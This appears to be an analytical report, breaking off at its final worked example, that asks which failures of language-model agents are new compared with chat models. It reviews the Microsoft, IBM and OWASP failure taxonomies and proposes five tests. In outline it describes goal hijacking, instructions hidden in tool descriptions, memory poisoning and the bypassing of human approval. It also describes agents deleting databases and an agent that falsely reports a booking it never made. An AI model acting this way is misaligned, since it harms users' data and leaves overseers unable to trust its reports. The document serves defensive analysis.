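# What makes a failure mode new when language models become agents

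## What changes when a language model becomes an agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people first used these models as chat assistants. They typed a question, the model wrote an answer, and they decided what to do next. Developers now also build AI agents by connecting the same models to software that can run commands, send messages or spend money, and letting them work through a task step by step. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, lists mistakes made by agents already in commercial use, including deleting live databases and exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records.

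A chat model could not have deleted a database, but the deletion was not necessarily a new kind of failure. The model inside the agent may have made the sort of mistake that chat models make every day, but this time the mistake ran as a command. Or something may have gone wrong that has no counterpart in a conversation. Anyone who has to prevent agent failures needs to know which are new in kind and which are old failures with larger effects. If the mistake is an old one, work that already reduces it in chat models should help agents too, and tests of the chat model should give some warning. If it is new, that work may not help and those tests may not give any warning.

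### The model and the harness

On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. A chat assistant seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. The model can also write a request to use a tool ("search for flights to Helsinki"), but that request is only text until another program carries it out.

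That other program is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. The terms are not settled. Hugging Face separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffolding, which holds the instructions and tool descriptions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses "harness" for everything around the model. This report uses that wider sense because the distinction that matters here is between the model and everything else.

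OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs a language model in a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured output that makes software do something. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final message. The main product is often the code that Codex has changed on the user's machine, which the final message only reports.

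### Once through the loop

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the loop by treating the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of something that must act without seeing the full state of its world. The notation is easier to follow with an example. An airline has cancelled a traveller's early flight from Lisbon to Helsinki, and she asks an agent to get her there before 18:00 the same day for at most €300.

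Her request is the goal, *g*. The true state of the world at step *t*, sₜ, includes every free seat, fare, and delay. The agent cannot see all of this, so it works from a belief state, bₜ, which is its current picture of the world. ("Belief" is the usual technical term and doesn't imply anything about a mind.) The table shows two passes through the loop in slightly simplified notation.

| Step | Notation | First pass | Second pass |
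|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g) | Find flights that land before 18:00 | Book the 10:45 flight for €260 |
| Tool call | aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ) | Query to the flight search tool | Request to the booking tool |
| Change in the world | sₜ₊₁ drawn from T(sₜ, aₜ) | None that matters | One seat fewer, €260 charged |
| Observation | oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ) | List of three flights | Confirmation number |
| Memory update | mₜ₊₁ = M(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) | Query and list enter the record | Booking enters the record |
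| Belief update | bₜ₊₁ = B(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁) | The 10:45 has seats and fits | The traveller has a seat |

T is a probability distribution because the same tool call can have different results. A booking may go through, or a network fault may stop it. The belief state is also part of the observation step, so what the agent takes from a page of search results depends partly on what it already believed. The agent can therefore keep a wrong belief even after reading correct data.

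The remaining symbol, rₜ, is a reward, a score that the environment returns for each action. Lin and colleagues measure success by the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This part of the formal model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores, and it fits a working agent only loosely. In Bolin's account of Codex, no score arrives during the run. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, so "You are booked on the 10:45" would end it even if no booking existed.

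A chat model fits the same notation, but the reader carries out most of the loop. The model's only action is to write text, the world changes only if the reader acts on it, and the next observation is whatever the reader types.

### Five added properties

Five properties distinguish a full agent from that thin case: tools, lasting memory and state, a long horizon, autonomy, and contact with other agents.

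Tools expand an agent's possible actions aₜ from writing text to changing files, accounts and machines. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. The study covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mostly because of general-purpose tools that give an agent control of a browser or a whole computer. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools people downloaded, so the figures are better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents actually do.

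Memory matters once the record mₜ lasts beyond the task. Hugging Face distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one run and sits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), from long-term memory, which the harness stores elsewhere and feeds back in later sessions. The agent's changes to its environment also persist. A file the agent edited yesterday is part of its input today, including any mistakes it made.

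The horizon is the number of dependent steps a task needs. Rebooking the flight took two passes, but Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. By then the conversation may no longer fit into the context window. When that happens, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, and later steps rely on this condensed account of the earlier ones.

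Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person approving each step. In the notation, it depends on whether a person must approve the plan pₜ before the agent takes the action aₜ. Stein points out that autonomy depends on how the agent is configured, not on which tools it has. For example, a user can let the coding agent Claude Code carry out many steps from a single prompt, or keep its permission checks in place, without changing its tools.

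Contact with other agents adds steps to the loop. In Lin and colleagues' version for groups, each agent also broadcasts messages to its neighbours, and a communication structure Gₜ, which records who is connected to whom, can change with every pass. The flight agent might hand the hotel search to a sub-agent and get back a result. As Hugging Face describes the arrangement, the flight agent would not need to know how the sub-agent reached that result. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves "agentic AI" for such coordinated groups and "AI agent" for a single system, though other writers use the terms interchangeably.

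All five come in degrees, and a system can have one without the others. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have tools but, in Stein's description, ask the user for input at most steps. A companion chatbot that remembers its user for months has lasting memory but can only write. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality, and profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a minimum threshold and then places systems on five scales, so a system can interact with its environment in advanced ways but be barely past the threshold in how it learns. The 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) are just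 as mixed, ranging from chat assistants with some added tools to browser agents and agents for businesses.

These lists differ because their purposes differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write about governance, where generality matters a good deal, and they have no separate dimension for memory or for contact with other agents. People who study failures need to consider the properties separately, because a report that "an agent" failed does not identify which property was responsible. An agent that can only read and summarise may fail much as a chat model does.

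### Failure mode, cause and effect

Reliability engineers, who study how machines break down, already distinguish a failure's mode from its cause and effects. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", such as a valve not opening or a program's timeout running out too early. Its entry for *failure cause* (2024) covers the circumstances that lead to the failure, and its entry for *failure effect* (2015) covers the consequences inside or beyond the failed item.

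Suppose the flight agent had booked a later flight that lands in Helsinki at 19:00, because the model calculated the arrival in Lisbon time and got 17:00. The traveller misses her meeting, which is an effect of the failure. Whether the time-zone error is the failure mode or its cause depends on which system we are analysing. Someone studying the model would call the failure mode "gives the wrong arrival time", while someone studying the agent would call it "books a flight that arrives too late" and treat the model's error as the cause.

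In *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Lindsey (2024) notes that one failure mode can cause another, and asks analysts to list effects on the element itself, on the next level up, and on the system as a whole. A fault inside a unit counts as a cause when the analyst treats the unit as a black box, but as a failure mode with an effect on the unit when the analyst works part by part. Lindsey's rule is to choose a level at the start and keep to it. Some of the disagreement about whether agents fail in new ways looks like a breach of that rule, with one side describing the model and the other the whole system.

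A case from the 1980s shows how an old failure mode can have a new effect. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiation therapy machines shared some software, including a bug. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it worked. An operator would type "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then move the cursor back up to correct it. If she did this quickly, the machine was set up for two different treatments at once, because one part of the program had already finished reading the settings and missed the change, while another part positioned the equipment according to the corrected entry.

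On the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, this software error blew fuses. It could happen three times a week when new students were learning to use the machine, and then not for months. Separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a patient due to receive 180 rads got between 16,500 and 25,000, according to later simulations. He died five months later. A second patient was overdosed the same way in April and died within three weeks.

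The failure mode was the same in both machines' software, but one machine shut itself down and the other delivered an overdose. An engineer looking at the software could rightly call the overdose an old bug, and a doctor looking at the whole machine could rightly call it a new danger. The bug was serious even though it was old. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety belongs to the system in which software runs and does not carry over when the software is moved to another machine. Stein makes a similar point about agents: the model determines how strong a tendency to misbehave is, and the available tools determine whether the tendency turns into harmful action. With a chat model, the person who reads the answer and decides what to do with it does the job of the protective circuit. This comparison covers only errors that chat models and agents share, and leaves open whether agents also have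 failures that chat models never had.

### New compared with what?

Suppose the booking tool is slow to reply, and the agent assumes the request failed and sends it again. The traveller now has two seats and two charges. No chat model can make this mistake, but programmers who build online shops know it well, and a flustered human assistant could make it too. Whether the failure is new depends on which systems the agent is being compared with.

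Whether a failure is new depends on the comparison class, the set of systems that agents are compared with. The obvious class is chat models, but many chat products now search the web or keep memories, so the clearest comparison is with a model that does neither. Agents can also be compared with ordinary software, with human organisations, which have always had to delegate work to people they cannot watch, and with the learning agents that came before language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect definitions of "agent" going back to a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts upon it. AlphaGo pursued a goal through long sequences of moves years before language models had tools. A failure that looks new compared with a chatbot's may be familiar to people who worked on systems like AlphaGo.

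A failure mode is new if its mechanism, the way the failure comes about, is absent from a stated comparison class. It is amplified if its mechanism is already known in that class but the failure happens more often or does more harm in an agent. Even a single source can need both terms. Stein writes in one place that agents create new risks beyond those of standard language models, and in another that they amplify risks of misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These statements are compatible only if they concern different failures, comparison classes or levels of the system.

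The definition is based on mechanisms rather than effects. A chat model affects the world only through its reader, so a definition based on effects would count almost everything that goes wrong with an agent as new, including the time-zone error that made the traveller miss her meeting.

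## How do published lists separate new failures from old ones?

Microsoft and IBM each published a list of agent failures in spring 2025 and marked every item as new or old. OWASP, an open-source community that ranks software security risks, already had a top ten for language models and published one for agents that December. Security teams use such lists to decide what to test. A team that misjudges whether a failure is new may rebuild a defence it already has or rely on one that does not work.

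### Microsoft's definition

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its April 2025 paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), lists ten novel failure modes and 17 existing ones. It defines a novel failure mode as one that is unique to agentic AI and has not been observed in non-agentic generative AI. An existing one also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. The list leaves out failures that an agent simply inherits from its model.

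Seven of the ten novel failure modes need more than one agent. For example, an attacker adds a hostile agent to a group, or gives it the same name as a trusted one. A chat model works alone, so nobody could have observed these failures in one. But by that standard, any failure in a message between agents would count as new, whatever caused it. In one sample scenario, an attacker uses an old method, ballot stuffing, by adding ten agents to a group that decides by vote and instructing them all to vote the same way.

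The other three novel failure modes come from autonomy, and two of them have precedents in the taxonomy. "Harms of allocation" covers an agent that manages calendars for colleagues around the world and favours those in the United States. Bryan and colleagues trace this to biases in the underlying language model, yet bias is one of their two examples of an existing failure. They describe "organizational knowledge loss" as a subset of overreliance. In their scenario, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to do the accounts. The same could happen to a company that outsourced its books to a human accountant. Knowledge loss also appears in their separate list of effects, so it is unclear whether it is a failure mode.

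The third has a better claim to being new. An agent whose job is to add entries to a database runs short of space and deletes the old entries to make room. A chat model has no continuing task that it could put ahead of someone's data, but the learning agents that came before language models did. Bryan and colleagues define novel failures by comparison with non-agentic generative AI, and existing failures by comparison with "other AI systems", which would include game-playing programs. A failure that researchers knew from game-playing programs but had never seen in a chat model would therefore be both novel and existing.

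### The 2026 revision

A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories in version 2.0. Three of the four reasons for the revision concern what people had built in the meantime. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, received over 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The Model Context Protocol became the usual way to connect tools, and 99 flaws in software that used it were publicly catalogued in 2025. Agents that operate a graphical interface moved from research into products. The fourth reason is that the red team spent twelve months attacking deployed agents and found failures it had not expected.

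Microsoft calls all seven categories new, but several are new only to the list. Version 1.0 covered "goal hijacking" under agent compromise, and the later version lists it separately. "MCP / plugin abuse" covers protocols that were not yet standard when the team wrote version 1.0. Microsoft says attacks through images or hidden text on a screen have "no meaningful precedent in v1.0", which compares them with the list's earlier edition.

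Microsoft itself points out precedents for two of the additions. In "capability disclosure", an agent reveals details such as its tool names or the structure of its instructions. This is an amplified failure by Microsoft's description. Chat models leak their instructions too, but Microsoft notes that the damage there is mostly to reputation, while an attacker can use the same leak from an agent to plan the next step.

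"Inter-agent trust escalation" is harder to classify as new or old. A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it does not have, and the agent that assigns the work accepts the claim without checking. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, an old software problem in which a program with few permissions gets a more powerful one to act on its behalf, but says the confusion here arises through natural language instead of system calls. This looks like a new way to exploit an old flaw, because in both cases the receiving side fails to verify who is asking. Microsoft recommends the familiar remedy of giving each agent an identity that others can verify cryptographically and never granting permissions based on the role an agent claims.

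Microsoft calls only one addition, agentic supply chain compromise, "novel". In an ordinary supply chain attack, someone hides malicious code in a component that other developers install. In the agentic version, the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. These instructions change the agent's behaviour even though the tool contains no malicious code. Microsoft argues that attackers did not have this way in before agents began reading tool descriptions from outside registries.

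A new place to attack does not by itself make a new mechanism. The attack combines a compromised component with instructions hidden in text, and the 2025 taxonomy already classed hidden instructions as an existing failure mode. The best argument for calling the combination new is that a scanner looking for malicious code would find nothing. But Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions like code, with signatures, fixed versions and scans for hidden instructions, and most of that is established software practice applied to a new kind of file.

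### IBM's tags

IBM's *AI agents* (2025), a paper by the company's AI Ethics Board, covers 22 items: 13 risks, five challenges such as evaluation, and four effects on society. IBM tags six of them as new:

- data bias that an agent introduces by changing a dataset
- redundant actions
- attacks on the outside resources an agent relies on
- function-calling hallucination, in which the model requests the wrong tool or gives it the wrong values
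- sharing confidential information with tools
- difficulty in reproducing an agent's behaviour

The other 16 are amplified, including misaligned actions, overreliance and all four effects on society. IBM compares agent risks with its own earlier table of risks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. In the IBM slides *Agentic AI*, Dalen (2025) describes new risks as "intrinsic to agentic AI" and amplified ones as known areas that agents intensify. Dalen also lists "unsupervised autonomy" as a new risk, but it is a property of some agents rather than a way they fail.

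IBM gives reasons for tagging risks and challenges as "new" or "amplified", though not for tagging effects on society, and the same reason often supports both tags. If an agent shares confidential information with a user, IBM tags the risk as amplified. If the agent shares it with a tool or another agent, IBM tags the risk as new. The reason in both cases is the agent's "multi-component nature with the ability to perform actions". The two leaks can differ in what happens afterward, since a person who receives a stranger's medical record may report it and a tool may just pass it on, but IBM describes how they happen in nearly the same way.

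The double booking from the flight example would count as a redundant action, and therefore as new. It is new compared with foundation models, but IBM's tag cannot record that online shops already knew about the problem.

IBM had already done the same for generative AI in its *AI risk atlas*, which tags risks as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or new with generative AI. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) tag prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) as specific to generative AI. For agents, IBM tags injection attacks that cross a trust boundary as amplified. An attack that counts as new in one generation of systems thus counts as old in the next, although the attack itself may not have changed.

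The atlas also contains an entry, "improper retraining", that is similar to one of the six new items, the agent paper's "data bias". Bagehorn and colleagues describe improper retraining as a model's bad output ending up in its training data and leading to more bad output. They tag it as amplified by generative AI. In data bias, an agent changes a dataset that it or others later use. In both, a system spoils its own future input, but data bias can do so between two steps of a single task, without retraining. Whether that makes it a new mechanism depends on how broadly we describe the mechanism, and IBM gives no rule for deciding this.

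### The lists side by side

The table pairs similar items from the two 2025 lists, but the matches are not exact. For instance, Microsoft's resource exhaustion requires an attacker, while IBM's redundant actions do not.

| What goes wrong | Bryan and colleagues | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes something up | Hallucinations: existing | Function-calling hallucination: new |
| An attacker works through a tool or outside data | Cross-domain prompt injection, tool compromise: existing | Attack on external resources: new |
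| The agent wastes computing resources | Resource exhaustion: existing | Redundant actions: new |
| The agent pursues its task at someone's expense | Prioritization leading to user safety issues: novel | Misaligned actions: amplified |
| The agent treats some people worse than others | Harms of allocation: novel | Discriminatory actions: amplified |
| People depend on the agent too much | Organizational knowledge loss: novel | Over- or under-reliance: amplified |
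| An attacker corrupts the agent's memory | Memory poisoning: existing | Unauthorized use: amplified |
| Nobody can trace why the agent acted | Insufficient transparency and accountability: existing | Unexplainable and untraceable actions: amplified |

The lists disagree on six of these eight pairs. Each company calls the failure new in three of them, so neither is simply quicker to call things new. In most of the disagreements, the company with the narrower description calls the failure new. Microsoft's "Hallucinations" covers any false content, which chat models often produce, while IBM's "Function-calling hallucination" covers only false content in a tool call, which a model without tools cannot produce. For unequal treatment, Microsoft has the narrower description. It covers an agent that has to share something out among several users, while IBM's covers discrimination in general.

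Including the agent's action in the description of an old failure can make it look new. For example, a time-zone error can look like a new failure when it is described as "books a flight that arrives too late." Lindsey's rule about choosing a level of analysis is meant to prevent this.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's agentic top ten ranks the most critical risks but does not tag them as new or old, though OWASP (2025) announced it as a guide to the "unique risks" of autonomous agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) go further, writing that once AI began to act, "the nature of security changed forever". They also acknowledge that OWASP had already written about "excessive agency", and they map the new list to the one for language models.

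Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes the entries of both lists, and the overlap is easy to see. Six of the ten agentic entries have a close relative in the 2025 list for language models:

| Agentic list | Language-model list |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain |
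| Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation |

The other four are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos explains identity abuse as a case of the confused deputy, an older problem from outside AI. The remaining three have no obvious precedent inside or outside AI, and two of them are about groups of agents.

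The four entries outside the table had less evidence behind them when the list came out. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real system or attack for five of the six entries in the table, but for only one of these four, rogue agents. Their example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database. In Sotiropoulos's account, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and then carried it out. His slides list hallucination among the risks of generative AI in general, so the example may belong with the older failures. The lack of cases for communication between agents and for cascades is weaker evidence against those entries, because failures that need many connected agents will be rare as long as few people run them.

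Sotiropoulos also lists memory poisoning among the "novel risks" of agentic AI, but Bryan and colleagues class it as an existing failure mode because "a few AI systems" already had memory.

### Not observed by whom?

Whether a failure counts as "not observed before" depends partly on which products have been released and who has tested them. If Microsoft had compiled its taxonomy before any chat product kept memories between conversations, memory poisoning would have been classed as novel, because nobody could have observed it in a non-agentic system. Once someone poisoned a chat product's memory, the same failure would have been classed as existing, even though nothing about it in agents had changed.

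The definition also depends on what counts as observing a failure in agents. In 2025, Microsoft said the taxonomy was grounded in "concrete and realistic failures" from its own testing. In the 2026 update, Microsoft calls version 1.0 "largely forward-looking" and says that a year of testing confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. The team therefore classed some failures as novel because it expected to see them in agents and had not seen them in chat models, which is a weaker contrast than the definition suggests.

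A definition based on observation is still useful, because anyone can check it against published reports without first working out how a failure happens, which is often unclear for language models. It also suits a red team, which first needs to know what its current tests will miss. If nobody has seen a failure in a chat model, the tests for chat models probably do not cover it. Microsoft presents the taxonomy as a tool for this kind of planning, and its advice to add all seven new categories to a team's tests makes sense whether or not their mechanisms are new.

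The labels are less useful for deciding which failures matter most. The failure Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, which the 2025 taxonomy had classed as existing. A team also cannot use the labels to judge whether its current defences will work. That depends on what causes the failure, and where people have seen it so far is only indirect evidence of the cause.

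## Which tests can tell a new failure from an amplified one?

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers argued about whether computers raised new moral problems or only old ones in a new setting. Lawyers soon had much the same argument about the internet. Each writer needed a criterion for calling a problem new, and most of these criteria can be adapted from ethics and law to agent failures.

### Unique problems and missing analogies

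Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), argued that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things for which there are no rules, or only inadequate ones. Often people also lack the concepts needed to write them. Before lawmakers could protect computer programs, for example, they had to decide whether a program was the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which patents cover.

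Not every misdeed involving a computer qualifies. If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, Moor considers this a matter for ordinary law, because the technology is not "essentially involved". Moor contrasts this with a bank programmer who diverts to his own account the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounds off interest. This is ordinary stealing too, Moor writes, but it depends on operations that nobody sees and raises the question of what policy would best detect and prevent it.

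*Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (Maner, 1996) describes a similar theft and draws a stronger conclusion. Someone who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts makes $6,000 a year, and no victim loses enough to care. Maner calls this "a kind of stealing that requires no taking". He sees a new kind of theft where the other philosopher sees an ordinary one, largely because Maner's description includes more of the details. The Microsoft and IBM lists disagree for a similar reason.

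Maner considers a problem unique to computing if it essentially involves computers, exploits a property that only computers have, and would not have arisen without them. The test is to look for a satisfactory analogy, a case involving some other machine from which people can readily transfer their moral judgements. One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on 19 September 1989, when its count of the days since 1 January 1900 reached 32,768, one more than its storage slot could hold. Maner rejects the analogy with a car's mechanical odometer, which also runs out of digits and goes back to zero, because the car keeps running, while the hospital's whole system collapsed.

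That is a difference in effect, since both counters overflowed and the hospital just had more depending on its counter. Maner also doubts that mechanical adding machines are a proper analogy, although they overflow in the same way, because he considers them primitive computers. The hospital's failure therefore looks unique only if we exclude the machines most like the one that failed. Maner's fallback is the "weaker view" that computers transform some old problems so thoroughly that those problems need separate study. But he had given up his earlier belief that problems "merely aggravated" by computers deserve special status.

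According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, the philosopher Herman Tavani argued that it is a fallacy to infer that a technology raises unique ethical issues because it has unique features. The same fallacy is easy to commit with agents. Agents have tools that a basic chat model lacks, but a failure involving a tool isn't necessarily new.

Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, takes a position between the two sides, calling computer problems new species of traditional moral issues. Disputes over ownership are centuries old, but nobody had previously tried to own a sequence of ones and zeros that anyone could copy without depriving the owner of it. Johnson also separates possibilities that a technology creates from those it enhances. Computers made it possible for one person alone in a room to disrupt thousands of lives with a virus.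 They only enhanced a shop's ability to record every sale, which it could always have done with enough money and effort.

Johnson's distinction is close to the one between new and amplified failures, and it depends just as much on how broadly someone describes the case. But Johnson also points out that always choosing the broad description amounts to presuming that nothing is ever new.

### The law of the horse

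*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) argues that a law course on horses would be shallow. Students would read cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but miss the general principles of contract and tort that decide those cases. Easterbrook, a federal judge, had the same objection to a separate law for the internet. He thought lawyers should develop sound rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks. Cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law, which could justify spending more on prosecution, but he argued that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

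*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) answered with cases in which a rule stops working although nobody has changed it. A shopkeeper can obey a ban on selling pornography to children because a child at the counter looks like a child. A website receives only a request, which looks the same whoever sent it. The ban had depended on sellers being able to see their customers, which lawmakers never needed to write down. Lawmakers can respond by changing the rule or the software, for instance with a browser that tells websites its user is a minor.

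Easterbrook's criterion is whether an existing rule covers the case, and Lessig's is whether the conditions that made the rule work still hold. An agent can meet the first criterion and fail the second. For example, the wording of the advice to check a chatbot's answer before relying on it also covers agents, but the advice assumes that someone reads the answer before anything happens.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, proposed a stricter test for robots. A technology counts as exceptional if preserving or rebalancing society's existing values requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions. A few new statutes are not enough, since dozens of American states already had laws about robots. But the change need not involve entirely new legal doctrines, since negligence existed before the railways arguably led courts to rely on it much more widely.

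Calo measures the size of the response, which is a poor guide to whether a problem arises in a new way. An old problem may require a new government agency if it becomes common enough, while a new problem may need only a small patch. But Calo also gives a reason to take changes in quantity seriously. The internet's cheap connections differed from post and telephone mostly in speed and scale, yet courts struggled to decide, for example, which state could hear a lawsuit against a website.

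### When more becomes different

A cost can fall gradually and still cross a threshold. The bank theft is profitable only if moving half a cent costs less than half a cent. Maner compares it with a heating-oil dealer who cheats each customer out of one cup per delivery. The dealer would need more sensitive meters, which might cost more than the stolen oil is worth. Maner also discusses computerised traders who profit from brief gaps between the price of shares and the price of contracts to buy them later. A person can do the arithmetic on paper, but not before the gap closes.

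These are still amplified problems under a mechanism-based definition, because the theft and the trade work the way they always would have. But they can abruptly become worth attempting. If a safeguard consists only of the time or money an attack would take, a gradual fall in either can remove it altogether. Easterbrook's cost continuum is therefore a good argument against calling a failure new, but it doesn't justify leaving the defences unchanged.

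In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) argues that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that scientists need new concepts to understand them. He accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but argues that knowing these laws is not enough to work out how large collections of particles behave.

His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it should flip. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars made by living things all spiral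 the same way and never flip. The same physical laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist can treat handedness as a fixed property of sugar but not of ammonia.

Anderson also notes that physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it. An agent might likewise consist of a familiar model and ordinary software and still fail in a way that nobody would work out from studying either. But Anderson doubts that simple physical systems offer a useful parallel to complex biological and cultural ones, and nothing in his argument identifies which systems have new properties. His series of molecules has no obvious point where one kind of behaviour ends and another begins. With language models, an apparent jump can also come from the choice of metric.

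### Five tests

The following tests adapt these criteria to agents. They help gather evidence about a failure's mechanism but do not define "new". Each result holds only for a stated comparison class.

In **the removal test**, researchers remove one property of the agent, such as its memory or tools, and see whether the underlying error disappears or only does less harm. The test turns Moor's question about the burglar into an experiment. If the error disappears, the property was probably part of the mechanism, and the failure is new compared with systems that lack it. If the error remains, the failure is amplified.

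The test is trivial if it only prevents the harm. No agent deletes files without a delete tool, so taking the tool away would make every wrongful deletion look new. A better version has the model make the same decision without being able to act on it. The tester gives the model the same list of files and asks in writing which ones are safe to delete. If it picks the wrong file there too, the error is old. If it answers correctly but deletes the wrong file as an agent, something about working as an agent contributes to the error. However, removing a property also changes the prompt, and the shorter prompt may have helped the model answer correctly. Some failures also need two properties at once, so removing either one makes them disappear.

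**The prediction test** checks whether a model's failures outside the agent predict the agent's failures. Suppose a model misreports a document's contents in two chat answers out of 100. If an agent built on it misreports its tools' results about as often, the failure looks amplified. A much higher rate would suggest a new failure, and so would a reversal in which the most reliable chat models made the least reliable agents.

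If a test predicts an agent's failures poorly, the tester may only have measured the wrong thing. Good prediction can also mislead, because stronger models tend to make fewer mistakes of many kinds, so scores on a barely related test may still track an agent's failures. The result also depends on how much people understand at the time. For example, physicists took decades to explain superconductivity, though the metals behaved the same way throughout.

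**The repair test** is to apply the remedy for the older failure and see whether it fixes this one. Easterbrook's view that existing rules can settle new cases suggests that if the remedy works, the failure is probably amplified. If the remedy does nothing, the failure may be new.

Lessig's example of the shop counter shows how this test can go wrong. A remedy may fail because it relied on something in the old setting, even though the failure is the same. The two Therac machines, for instance, shared a bug, and the lack of protective circuits on one of them did not make the bug new. A remedy that works can also mislead. Making a careful person approve every step would stop many failures, old and new, so its success is weak evidence of whether a failure is new.

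**The detection test** checks whether a failure is visible in a single output or only in a whole run or system. A failure visible in one output is probably amplified, because people testing chat models could have found it. If each step looks correct and only the sequence is wrong, the failure may be new.

But hidden failures are not always new. A chatbot can contradict in its fortieth message what it wrote in its second. Neither message shows the failure alone, and no agent is involved. What testers can see also depends on their equipment. Moor recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce malfunctions, including ones that depended on other malfunctions, but never several independent ones at once. The real accident involved several independent malfunctions. Engineers soon reprogrammed the simulator to produce such combinations,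 which let operators see them in training but didn't change how the plant could fail.

**The precedent test** is to look for an earlier description of the same mechanism and note what kind of system it describes. If the mechanism was already known in ordinary software, as the confused deputy was, the failure is not new compared with software, though it may still be new compared with chat models. If a thorough search finds no precedent, the failure is more likely to be new in general.

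Any failure can seem to have a precedent or lack one, though, depending on how narrowly we describe it. Maner's condition on analogies helps here, even if one rejects his verdict on the odometer. A precedent should count only if something carries over from it, such as the cause of the failure or a way to prevent it. A search can also miss precedents, since companies do not publish all their accidents.

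### One false booking

Suppose the agent tells the traveller in Lisbon, "You are booked on the 10:45", and she learns at the airport that she has no seat. The log shows that the agent searched for flights but never called the booking tool. The case is invented, so the results below are predictions from this description, and a real investigation might find otherwise.

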